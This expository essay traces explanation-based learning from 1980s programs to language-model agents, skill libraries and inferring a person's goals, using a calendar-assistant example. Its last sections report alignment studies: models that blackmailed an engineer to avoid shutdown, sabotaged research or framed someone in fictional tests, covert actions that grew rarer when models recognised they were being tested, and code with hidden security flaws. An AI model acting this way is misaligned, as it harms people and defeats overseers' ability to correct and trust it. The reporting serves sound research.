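The best supported of the three claims is that people use what they know when they learn. Experiments on potlatches, balloons, physics problems and robots support it, with different measures and in several laboratories. There is also evidence that people can generalize from one case, mainly from the experiments on the savings club and the other two plans. Ahn and Brewer (1993), in *Psychological Studies of Explanation-Based Learning*, limit this second claim to subjects the learner already knows a lot about.

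There is much less evidence that the process resembles a proof. The strongest evidence is that people discard details that play no part in an explanation, and that infants learn little when they cannot explain what they see, but much looser reasoning would produce the same results. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 how loose people's reasoning can be. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how one worked. Most people lowered their ratings after trying. They had felt that they had an explanation when they had only a few of its parts, whereas a program with only those parts would have failed to complete its proof.

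The programs that best match human data do not rely on strict proof. Pazzani's model used imprecise beliefs, and Cascade used guesses that do not hold in general. Mooney's *Induction Over the Unexplained* (1993) describes a program that explains as much of a concept as its theory allows and learns the rest from examples. The program reproduced experimental results on how background knowledge affects learning.

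## Language models as the source of explanations

Cascade and the other looser models of human learning still needed researchers to write their rules, even if some rules were only guesses. A language model can explain an example in almost any subject without hand-written rules. But its explanation is generated text rather than a proof, so the designers of recent systems have had to find other ways to decide which explanations to trust and what to learn from them.

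### Text in place of a proof

To explain why the red box is safe on the end table, EBG needs someone to write rules about weight and define a safe stack. Given the same question, a language model will produce something like "the box is small and light, and the table is sturdy". If the table has a glass top, its answer may also include the risk of a sharp corner cracking the glass, which the written theory leaves out. The same model can also generate explanations of a kidnapping, a circuit or a diagnosis, each of which needed its own domain theory in the 1980s.

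In exchange, the learner gives up validity. *Theory-Based Inductive Learning* (2013) describes EBG as "truth preserving and nonampliative", meaning that its rules are true if the theory is, and add nothing to it. Explanations generated by a language model are neither. They also don't show which features are safe to ignore. EBG can ignore the box's colour because a complete proof didn't use it. A generated explanation that mentions only the box's small size leaves out its density, which matters because a small block of lead could be too heavy for the table.

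The learner also loses the visible boundary to its knowledge that ODYSSEUS and Instructo-Soar relied on. *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation program that combines Soar with a language model, keeps this boundary by consulting the model only when its own rules reach an impasse. Chunking then turns the model's answer into a permanent rule. If the answer is wrong, the rule will be wrong too, and the next similar case will produce no impasse that would prompt the program to recheck it.

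### Written lessons for agents

An *agent*, in this context, is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a search engine or a database. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RIMRULE*, describe a system that gives an agent written lessons drawn from its mistakes:

1. The agent attempts a set of training questions. The system keeps the failed attempts and pairs each with a correct one.
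2. A language model compares the two, explains the underlying mistake, and writes an if-then rule without the details of that question.
3. The system repeats the question with the rule in the agent's instructions, and discards the rule if it doesn't help.
4. It translates the remaining rules into a fixed vocabulary so that it can match them to new questions.
5. It removes or broadens rules to get a smaller set.

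For one question, the agent had to name the maternal grandfather of Viacheslav I of Kiev. It searched for the grandfather directly and found no data. The resulting rule is to find the intermediate relatives one at a time, here starting with the mother.

The last step balances the length of the rules against the number of failures they correct. If the rules correct k of n failures, the system tries to reduce

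cost = α × (total length of the rules) − [k ln(k/n) + (n − k) ln(1 − k/n)]

Suppose α is 1 and the rules correct 90 of 100 failures. Dropping a rule of length 6 removes 6 from the cost. If the remaining rules correct 88 failures, the second part of the cost rises by about 4, so the system drops the rule. If they correct only 85, it rises by about 10, so the system keeps the rule. The formula works only when the rules correct more than half the failures, because below that point the cost falls as they correct fewer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case where the rules correct nothing, and rely on starting with a set of rules that already performs well.

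They tested the rules with Llama 3.2, a small model, on two collections of questions that require tools:

| Questions | Correct without rules | Correct with rules |
|---|---|---|
| ToolHop, random sample | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| ToolHop, tools not seen in training | 35.1% | 43.1% |
| BFCL, random sample | 50.1% | 56.6% |
| BFCL, tools not seen in training | 45.0% | 48.5% |

The gains are consistent but modest. The largest, eight points, comes from a test of only 51 questions, so it amounts to about four questions. Rules learned from one model usually helped other models too.

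With a theory of the genealogy tool, EBG could have derived when a direct search fails, for instance because the tool stores only parents and children. The learned rule doesn't include this condition, so it would also apply to a tool that can look up grandfathers directly. Repeating the question shows that the rule helped in that case but doesn't explain why.

### Lessons that lose their conditions

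Other agents have learned lessons that are too broad. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), an agent turned the observation that it should go back before starting a new search into a rule to always go back from a results page. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent running simulated science experiments stored the advice that changing the state of a substance may require a lighter, a fire or an oven, although many such tasks require cooling. EBG avoids this error when its theory is correct, because regression carries every condition of the proof into the rule.

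The opposite error also occurs. *MIND-Skill* (2026) warns against both lessons that keep details such as exact data field names and lessons so abstract that they only restate the task. The designers of STRIPS faced the same two risks with the robot's rooms, but they could rerun a proof to see which details had to stay.

Many agents store longer lessons as *skills*, which are folders of instructions that may include scripts. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 professional tasks. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent across 18 combinations of model and agent software. In three of these combinations, agents also wrote their own skills before a fresh session attempted the task. These agents did 8 to 12 points worse than agents with no skills.

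Part of the reason was that agents often ignored the skills. In ten of the twelve runs that Li and colleagues inspected, the agent never opened them. When agents did use the skills, they could follow mistakes without questioning them. One skill for calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan gave the scan's units as millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agents ran it and submitted masses that were wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's checker later accepted the millimetre reading as well, so the units may have been ambiguous, but the skill gave them without qualification.

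These agents were told not to solve the task while writing the skill, so they had no worked example to explain. Results are better when agents learn from attempts and test what they write. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that accepts a correction only if a new attempt makes progress on the original failure, and reports a 60.7 per cent success rate on SkillsBench, higher than with human-written skills. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), lessons from 16 failed tasks raised success on 86 new tasks by 9 to 17 points. The lessons helped only where the new tasks still produced the same kind of failure.

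### Libraries from programs and proofs

EBG generalizes one solution by working out what made it succeed, but a system can also learn by comparing many solutions and storing the parts they share. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, did this with computer programs. It alternated between solving tasks and looking for fragments it could store as new functions to make the solved programs shorter. Suppose a 12-symbol fragment occurs in five programs, and calling a stored function takes 2 symbols. Writing the fragment out each time takes 60 symbols, but storing it once and calling it five times takes 22. If it occurs only once, storing and calling it takes 14 symbols instead of 12, so it isn't worth storing.

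LEGO-Prover applied a similar idea to mathematics. It used a language model to write *lemmas*, small theorems that help to prove larger ones, and stored those that the proof checker Isabelle accepted. Its designers reported that the growing library helped it prove more theorems. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) found no lemma that LEGO-Prover had copied word for word into more than one successful proof. With GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover proved 29.3 per cent and a simpler method proved 23.1 per cent when both had the same number of attempts. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing, and with equal computing the figures were 23.8 and 23.1 per cent.

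Si also worked on *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later system that reuses its lemmas more successfully. In its "wake" stage, DreamProver tries to prove training theorems and breaks difficult ones into smaller theorems. In its "sleep" stage, it groups similar theorems, and a language model proposes a more general lemma for each group. For example, x² + 1 ≥ 2x and 4a² + b² ≥ 4ab are both cases of p² + q² ≥ 2pq. A lemma enters the library only after the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of it, and DreamProver removes the least-used lemmas when the library is full.

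With GPT-5.3-Codex, DreamProver proved 104 of 154 inequalities, compared with 55 when it had no library. Its lemmas also appeared in proofs of new theorems:

| Subject | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used on new theorems | Total uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 |

This is much better evidence of a useful library than LEGO-Prover provided, but it is strongest for inequalities. In number theory, at least 21 of the 29 lemmas appeared only once. Zhang and colleagues also report that DreamProver used 48 per cent fewer output tokens (units of text) than an earlier system on the test theorems, not counting the tokens used to build the library.

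DreamProver's lemmas are as reliable as EBG's rules, although they don't come from the proof of an example. The language model may guess a lemma for a bad reason, but Lean proves it independently. In Dietterich's terms, the library therefore only speeds up inference.

### Explanations that a prover accepts

A proof checker can also test explanations written in ordinary language. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presents Faithful-Refiner, which works on pairs of sentences where the second should follow from the first. In one pair, a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the conclusion is that there are people outside. The language model gives the explanation that a man and a woman are at the park, and translates all three sentences into logic.

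Isabelle cannot complete the proof because no sentence establishes that someone at the park is outside. Faithful-Refiner passes the failed step back to the language model, which revises the explanation. This process can repeat for up to ten rounds. Once a proof succeeds, the system discards every sentence the proof did not use, as EBG would.

The table gives results for the best model, DeepSeek-V3, on 100 examples of each kind. The last column is for an earlier system, Explanation-Refiner, from *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024).

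| Subject of the sentences | Valid at first | Valid after revision | Earlier system, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes (e-SNLI) | 41% | 95% | 69% |
| Science facts (QASC) | 17% | 90% | 38% |
| Longer science explanations (WorldTree) | 7% | 73% | 31% |

"Valid" here means that the conclusion follows from the sentences, not that the sentences are true. From "all animals are mammals", Isabelle can prove that a lizard is a mammal. Faithful-Refiner therefore has the language model check words such as "all" and "some" against what is true of the world. When Quan and colleagues removed this check, the share of valid explanations fell only from 73 to 70 per cent for WorldTree and rose slightly for the other two sets. But people who inspected a sample of the translations found more of these errors, which the prover had not detected. The errors appeared in 38 per cent of the WorldTree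 translations they inspected.

With Faithful-Refiner, a failed step again shows that something is missing, but the same language model then fills the gap. Faithful-Refiner also stores no general rule for later cases, so it corresponds to EBG's explanation stage without the generalization stage.

### How close the likeness is

Each system has something in place of most parts of EBG:

| Part of EBG | RIMRULE | DreamProver | Faithful-Refiner |
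|---|---|---|---|
| Goal concept | No definition, only a correct attempt at each question | The theorem to prove | The sentence that should follow |
| Domain theory | Whatever the language model learned in training, plus descriptions of the tools | Lean's logic and existing mathematics | Sentences that the model writes for each case |
| Operationality criterion | A short rule in a fixed vocabulary | A lemma similar in form to the theorems in its group | None |
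| Check | Repeating the failed questions | Lean | Isabelle |

Of the three groups, only Gao and colleagues say they "follow *Explanation-Based Learning*", which they do when they explain a failure and remove its particular details. They cite both 1986 papers. Yet DreamProver is closer to EBG in the respect that mattered most to Mitchell and colleagues, because it can justify what it stores. Its designers trace it to DreamCoder and the "wake-sleep" training of neural networks. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) likewise traces the skills of today's agents to DreamCoder's kind of library learning. Nobody seems to have called this work a revival of explanation-based learning, or to have published an argument against the comparison.

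### When a library stops paying

Like PRODIGY's rules, a stored skill can take more time to use than it saves. A correct rule in PRODIGY could only waste time, but a large library of skills can also lead an agent to choose the wrong skill or none. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose the right skill more than 90 per cent of the time from libraries of up to 20 skills, but only about 20 per cent of the time from a library of 200. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. In *Skill-Use* (2026), by contrast, performance dropped as the library grew from one skill to ten, then changed little up to 30, and most failures came from agents that used no skill.

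Proof checking doesn't prevent this problem. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the repeated refinement and the grouping of similar theorems, DreamProver's library became too large to search well. It then proved 53 inequalities, two fewer than with no library.

Better retrieval helps. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) records which skills depend on one another and still outperforms simpler methods with as many as 2,000 skills. But *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, concludes that such methods postpone the decline and that nobody has shown how to remove it in general.

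Other systems discard skills, as PRODIGY discarded rules. *Selm* (2026) describes one that scores each skill by the results of the tasks that used it and retires skills with low scores. This is a weaker test than Minton's, because a skill used mostly on easy tasks can score well even if agents would have succeeded without it. COMPOSER avoided this problem by estimating what each rule would have saved.

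## What explanations can teach about a person's goals

A system that retires unhelpful skills needs a definition of success, which its designers supply, just as they supply EBG's goal concept. A machine that works for a particular person often has no such definition. It has to infer what she wants from her actions and the reasons she gives.

A goal concept such as "safe to stack" describes pairs of objects whether or not anyone wants to stack them. But people group many things by what they want to do with them, so a person's goal can determine which goal concept a learner should use.

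### From a purpose to a concept

Mitchell and colleagues listed the origin of goal concepts among their open problems and pointed to work by one of their number. Kedar-Cabelli (1985), in *Purpose-Directed Analogy*, designed a system that derives the definition of an everyday object from its purpose. A hot cup, for example, has the purpose of letting someone drink hot liquid. The system finds a plan that ends in drinking, then collects what each action in the plan requires of the cup:

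| Action | What the cup must allow | What provides it in a ceramic mug |
|---|---|---|
| Pour the liquid in | The cup can contain it | Open cylinder |
| Keep it there for a while | The cup can hold hot liquid | Non-porous, insulating material and a flat bottom |
| Grasp the cup | A person can grasp it while it is hot | Handle and insulating material |
| Pick it up | A person can lift it | Low weight and a flat bottom |
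| Drink | A person can drink from it | Open cylinder |

The middle column is the functional definition that EBG needed as an input in the cup problem. The mug's colour, maker and serial number are left out because they play no part in the plan.

The definition of a cup depends on its purpose. If the cup is an ornament, the plan might be to put it on a shelf and look at it, so its colour would matter but its insulation would not. *Formulating Concepts According to Purpose* (Kedar-Cabelli, 1987) presented a working program that derives different definitions of a cup from different purposes.

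The 1985 paper also sketched a legal case about a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule is meant to keep out things that people drive and that interfere with the use of the park. A car is the clear precedent because it makes noise, pollutes the air and may flatten the lawn. An 18-year-old who speeds through on a bicycle, trampling the flowers, interferes in similar ways, so the bicycle counts as a vehicle. By the same reasoning, a bicycle wheeled quietly along a path probably doesn't.

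People also form categories around a purpose. Barsalou (2026), in *Ad Hoc Categories*, gives the example of children, pets and family heirlooms, which seem to have little in common until someone has to decide what to save from a burning house. A similarity-based learner would struggle with such a category, because its members are alike only in relation to what somebody wants.

Kedar-Cabelli's 1985 design, however, still needed to be given a single purpose for each concept, and it left open whether a system could infer purposes from context or deal with conflicting ones. Keller's MetaLEX similarly derived the concept of a useful step from the aim of saving time, which a person had to specify. To learn a person's goals, a machine has to reason in the other direction, from an action or a remark to the purpose behind it.

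### Moving a meeting

Suppose Priya has a project meeting on Wednesday from three to four. She moves it to nine on Thursday morning and tells her calendar assistant that she has to collect her daughter from school.

If the assistant already has rules about schools and knows that Priya wants her daughter collected on time, it can treat the case much like the cup. The plan is to leave the office, travel to the school and be at the gate when it closes. The school closes at 3:15 and the journey takes 20 minutes, so Priya has to be free from 2:55. Regression replaces these times with variables. With c for the closing time, r for the length of the journey, and s and e for the start and end of meeting m, the learned rule is:

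SCHOOL-DAY(d) ∧ ON(m, d) ∧ CLOSES(d, c) ∧ JOURNEY(r) ∧ STARTS(m, s) ∧ ENDS(m, e) ∧ LESS(s, c) ∧ LESS(c − r, e) → CLASHES(m)

A meeting on a school day clashes if it starts before the school closes and ends after Priya has to leave. After learning this rule from one case, the assistant can leave a meeting that ends at 2:30 where it is, move an eleven o'clock meeting on a day when the school closes at noon, and stop moving meetings in the holidays. The Calendar Apprentice could not have learned any of this from a single meeting.

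Most of the knowledge in this rule was there before Priya gave her reason. What a reason adds depends on what the assistant lacks:

| What the reason supplies | In this case | What the assistant needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The features that mattered | The day and time of the meeting, but not its subject or who attends | Rules about schools, and the fact that Priya wants her daughter collected |
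| A new rule | A child of six can't go home alone | Most of an explanation, with one step missing |
| Evidence between candidate goals | Priya wants to be free at three, rather than to hold meetings in the morning | Both goals on a list of possibilities |
| The goal itself | Priya wants her daughter collected on time | A way to record a goal that isn't on the list |

A person's stated reason is evidence of their goal, but it doesn't prove it. Suppose the assistant thinks it three times as likely that Priya prefers morning meetings as that she needs to be free at three. Moving her meeting to the morning fits both goals equally well, so it doesn't change these odds. Suppose half of the people who need to be free at three would mention a child, but only one in fifty of those who prefer mornings would use a child as an excuse. If Priya mentions a child, the odds change from 3 to 1 for mornings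 to 3 × 0.02 against 1 × 0.5, or about 1 to 8. The assistant should then be about 89 per cent confident that she needs to be free at three, but it should be less confident about a person who often makes excuses.

### How background theory limits learning

Now suppose that the designers built the assistant for a company that cares about productivity, and that its domain theory contains only these rules:

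```
Output rule:    MORE-OUTPUT(t, u) → GOOD-MOVE(u, t)
Morning rule:   MORNING(t) ∧ AFTERNOON(u) → MORE-OUTPUT(t, u)
Absence rule:   PRESENT(t) ∧ ABSENT(u) → MORE-OUTPUT(t, u)
```

GOOD-MOVE(u, t) means that it is a good idea to move a meeting from time u to time t. PRESENT and ABSENT refer to Priya. A general argument suggests that this assistant cannot learn her goal from her reason:

1. A learner interprets a reason using the concepts and rules it already has.
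2. Whatever it concludes therefore follows from those rules and the facts of the case.
3. If the rules and facts leave out a goal, the learner cannot derive that goal from them.
4. When a person acts on such a goal, the learner must either fail to explain the action or explain it by some other goal.

The argument applies Dietterich's point about knowledge in general to the special case of a person's goals.

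Both outcomes in step 4 can happen to Priya. If she had moved the meeting to five on Wednesday instead, none of the rules would apply, because five is also in the afternoon and the assistant has no record that she would be absent at three. EBG would learn nothing from the case, and a designer might have told the assistant to treat such cases as mistakes.

From its rules, the assistant proves that moving the meeting to Thursday morning increases output, because nine o'clock is in the morning and three is in the afternoon. It learns to move afternoon meetings to the morning, and may soon offer Priya 8:30, when she is taking her daughter to school. Her remark about her daughter makes no difference, because none of the rules mentions children.

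A somewhat better assistant could recognize the school run as an absence. It could then prove from the absence rule that the meeting would achieve more on Thursday, when Priya is there. It would learn to keep meetings away from the school run, which would look right, but its theory would still contain no goal except output. If it could arrange for Priya's daughter to wait at the school until five, the theory might imply that this was better than moving the meeting, since Priya could then attend on Wednesday. Correct behaviour on meetings is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has learned why she moves them.

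### Learning beyond the starting theory

Step 2 of the argument is open to challenge, because a reason can add something to the learner's theory, as the remark about explosive red blocks did for Instructo-Soar. Designers can also leave room for facts about what people want by making the goal concept more abstract:

WANTS(p, g) ∧ SERVES(u, t, g) → GOOD-MOVE(u, t)

Under this definition, a move is good if it serves something the person wants, and output is only one possible value of g. Priya's reason can then add the fact WANTS(Priya, COLLECTED(daughter)), which no rule about productivity implies. The assistant doesn't have to derive her goal because she has stated it.

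The new fact helps only as far as the assistant understands the terms in it. If the assistant has no rules about COLLECTED, it can store the statement but can't work out which meetings conflict with it. It might learn to move a meeting whenever Priya mentions collecting her daughter, much as Instructo-Soar learned only to avoid red blocks when its instructor said "Trust me". But it couldn't predict that she would also leave work if the school phoned to say that her daughter was ill. Each further explanation could add a rule about the term and gradually improve the assistant's understanding.

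A learner can also extend its own vocabulary. According to Mitchell and colleagues, LEX2's definition of odd integers came from STABB, a component that Paul Utgoff built. An integral such as ∫cos⁷x dx shows how a program could come to need the term:

1. Set one cosine aside, which leaves cos⁶x.
2. Write cos⁶x as (cos²x)³, which is (1 − sin²x)³.
3. Put u in place of sin x, so that the leftover cosine becomes part of du. The integral is now ∫(1 − u²)³ du, which is a polynomial.

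The second step works only if subtracting 1 from the exponent and dividing by 2 gives a whole number. STABB used this test to define its new term, with x counted as odd if (x − 1)/2 is an integer. LEX's vocabulary had no term for "odd", but it already included subtraction, division and integers.

STABB therefore shows that a learner can name concepts missing from its starting list of terms. But the new term abbreviates something the old ones could already express, so STABB doesn't show that a learner can get a goal from rules that leave it out. By the same method, the productivity assistant could invent a term for "times when Priya is away and can't be moved" and use it to plan meetings, but the term would not imply that her daughter's safety matters to her.

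Another reply is that a failed explanation can prompt a question, as it did in Instructo-Soar. An assistant that can't explain why Priya moved a meeting to five o'clock could ask her. This doesn't work for the move to Thursday morning, because the assistant has a proof for that move, so no failure prompts it to ask.

A stated reason can reveal this second kind of error, because the assistant can compare it with its own proof. The proof from the morning rule uses only the two times and leaves out Priya's daughter. EBG would normally drop the daughter as irrelevant, but Priya has just given her as the reason, so her absence more likely means that the proof is the wrong one. An assistant that asked about every such mismatch would catch the mistaken rule about mornings. It would not catch the proof from the absence rule, which uses the school run but treats it as an obstacle.

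### Behaviour that fits several goals

A learner whose theory includes many possible goals may still be unable to choose among them. Dietterich illustrated this with the cartoon cat Garfield, who walks to the refrigerator, takes out a lasagna, a meat loaf and a carton of milk, and consumes all of them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to eat, but he may instead want to weigh as much as possible, or believe that the refrigerator will explode unless he empties it. His behaviour is rational under all three explanations, and we reject the last two only because they conflict with what we already know.

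Dietterich also noticed that goals inferred from behaviour in this way never conflict. An agent has already settled any conflict by the time it acts, so an observer needs only one consistent set of goals to explain the result. Priya may have badly wanted to hold the meeting on Wednesday. An observer who sees only the new time needn't assume this, but her saying that she *has* to collect her daughter suggests that she gave something up.

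Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a stronger result in 2018. They described a person with two parts: a *reward function* R, which assigns a value to each outcome or action, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. A planner can include a person's biases and mistakes. If π is everything the person would do in every situation, then any pair for which p(R) = π fits perfectly, and there are always several very different ones:

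| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for Priya |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the best action | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to make exactly these moves for their own sake |
| Always chooses the worst action | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates every move she makes and always does what she hates most |
| Ignores rewards and produces π | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
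| Mostly sensible, with some lapses | High when her daughter is safe and the project goes well | The ordinary interpretation |

More observations can't decide between these pairs, because π already covers every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. Running the planner on the reward function in any pair that fits produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. The first three pairs consist of π and a short fixed recipe, so they are about as simple as any pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the ordinary interpretation is probably more complex, because it has to separate Priya's goals from her lapses.

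A learner can still infer a person's goals, but it needs assumptions about how people act on their goals, which it cannot get from behaviour alone. The inverse planning models of Baker and colleagues, for instance, assume that people mostly take efficient routes. A person's stated reasons don't remove the need for assumptions, because speaking is also behaviour, and her words would also fit the planner that always picks the worst action. But the modest assumption that people's sincere accounts of their goals are usually about right eliminates the strange pairs in the table.

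### When none of the candidate goals fits

If the right goal isn't on a learner's list of candidates, Bayes's rule still divides all the probability among the candidates, so one of them can come to look nearly certain even though all are wrong.

In 2018, Andreea Bobu and colleagues studied robot arms that learn a person's goal when the person pushes them to correct their motion. Their robot had a fixed list of things a person might care about, such as how close the arm came to the table. If someone pushed the arm for a reason outside that list, the push looked inefficient under every goal the robot considered. The robot treated such a push as unexplained and changed its estimate of the person's goal less.

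A version of Priya's case shows the effect. Suppose she moves the meeting to five on Wednesday, and the assistant considers only two goals, holding the meeting when people are fresh and holding it soon. It gives each time a value under each goal:

| Time | Value if she wants people fresh | Value if she wants to meet soon |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, three | 1 | 2 |
| Wednesday, five (chosen) | 0 | 1 |
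| Thursday, nine | 2 | 0 |

In a common model of choice, the probability of choosing time t is proportional to e^(β × value of t). β measures how reliably the person picks what serves her goal. When β is 0, she chooses at random.

If the assistant assumes that β is 1, the probability of choosing five o'clock is 0.09 if her goal is freshness and 0.24 if her goal is to meet soon. If it considered the goals equally likely at first, it would now be 73 per cent sure that she wants to meet soon. After three such moves it would be 95 per cent sure, even though she would have kept the meeting at three o'clock if she wanted to meet soon.

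The assistant avoids this mistake if it also estimates β. Under either goal, the highest probability it can give her choice is one in three, when β is 0. It should conclude that neither goal explains her choice, and keep both as likely as they were before. If it then adds a goal of keeping three o'clock free and otherwise meeting soon, five o'clock has the highest value, and a larger β fits. With values of 2 for five o'clock, 1 for Thursday and 0 for three o'clock, a β of 3 gives her choice a probability of 0.95.

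The learner can't tell from a low β what is missing, or whether the person was just careless. In later work by Bobu and colleagues, the robot asked for help when its confidence was low. The person guided its arm through positions that showed the missing feature, and the robot learned the feature before it resumed learning about the person's goal. Priya could teach her assistant a missing feature by giving a spoken reason. But asking only when confidence is low has the same weakness as waiting for a proof to fail. If she moves the meeting to Thursday morning, the goal of freshness fits very well, so the assistant will be confident in the wrong goal and won't ask.

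### Training language models on reasons

A language model is trained on so much writing about parents and schools that it is unlikely to misinterpret Priya's meaning. The difficulty for its developers is getting it to act on goals they can describe but cannot fully illustrate with examples. Some recent experiments test whether a model generalizes better if its training includes reasons as well as examples of good behaviour.

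Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report such experiments at Anthropic on its own Claude models. They started from a known fault. In fictional tests where a model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved across three kinds of test, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then trained it further on different sets of examples:

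| Additional training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar situations | About 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss the model's values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More refusals of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical problems of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Both kinds of refusal show the same action. To get the refusals with reasons, the researchers had the model write its answers with an added instruction about honesty, openness and respect for human decisions, then removed the instruction before training. The advice examples differ more from the tests, since the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet they worked as well with much less text. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

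We would expect this if reasons help a model identify which features matter. A model that has seen many refusals to blackmail could learn only to avoid blackmail in stories about shutdowns. An explanation of why it is wrong to coerce people with private information also applies to other settings. Kutasov and colleagues found a related pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like the tests and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such situations.

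The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than its mere presence. In the last stage of preparing the advice examples, a Claude model rewrote each answer to match the *constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this stage, misbehaviour was 19 per cent, close to the original rate, even though the unrevised answers were also advice on ethical problems and Claude wrote them under an instruction to follow the constitution. The refusals with reasons may also have differed from the plain ones in tone, openness and care, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

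Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. The stories could describe a character's motives as well as its actions. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvements from this type of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The researchers acknowledge that they mostly tested two smaller classes of Claude model, used Anthropic's own evaluations, and could not rule out harmful behaviour in situations they hadn't tested. They also don't know exactly why the methods work. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and other laboratories may find that different models respond differently.

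OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported a similar result in 2025. They trained two reasoning models to consult written principles against covert action before acting. Across a wide range of tests not used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. These figures compare the models before and after training, so they don't separate the effect of the principles from the effect of practice. The trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made covert actions rarer.

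An independent 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues gives clearer evidence that a stated purpose changes what a model learns. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time. In a control version, the answers contained the same flawed code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model trained on that version showed almost none of the wider misbehaviour. The same code was evidence of a malicious or a helpful goal, depending on whether the request gave a legitimate reason for it.

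None of these experiments tests whether a model can learn one person's goals from the reasons she gives. The developers wrote the principles, or chose the purpose in the request, and then measured how the model behaved, so the experiments are closer to teaching a model a chosen goal than to having it discover an unknown one.

### Why a person has the goal

Priya's reason explains the move by connecting it to a result she wants. A proof can represent this kind of link, and a learner can ask for another. She wants to collect her daughter so that the child is not alone outside the school, and she wants that so that her daughter is safe. If the assistant asks why she wants her daughter to be safe, she may answer that she loves her. Her love is a reason to have the goal, rather than a further result of her daughter's safety. Her earlier answers were reasons to think that an action would achieve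 the goal.

EBG deals only with the earlier kind. When Mitchell and colleagues recast DeJong's kidnapping program in their own terms, they defined its goal concept as a sequence of actions after which a person who was not wealthy is wealthy. The definition would be the same whether or not wealth was worth having.

A learner that can represent only means and results may treat something a person wants for its own sake as a means to something else. The productivity assistant, for example, might add a rule that parents work better when they aren't worried about their children. It could then prove that Priya's daughter should be safe because her safety increases Priya's output. The proof may be correct, but it gives the wrong account of what Priya wants. It implies that she should stop collecting her daughter in any week when the school run would harm her work more than worrying would.

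The two accounts predict different choices, so the assistant can test them. It can ask Priya whether she would still go if it delayed the project by a day, or wait until the two goals conflict. If she goes anyway, she isn't doing the school run for the sake of output. The assistant only needs to record that Priya ranks a child's safety above a day's work, without proving that she is right, and to give her goals weight because its designers made helping her part of its goal concept.

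A language model can also record a goal without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues asked models trained on the constitution what Claude thinks about various questions, then asked the same questions with "you" in place of "Claude". The answers still differed, even for Claude Opus 4.5. The models reported the values of the character they had read about more fully than they expressed those values as their own.
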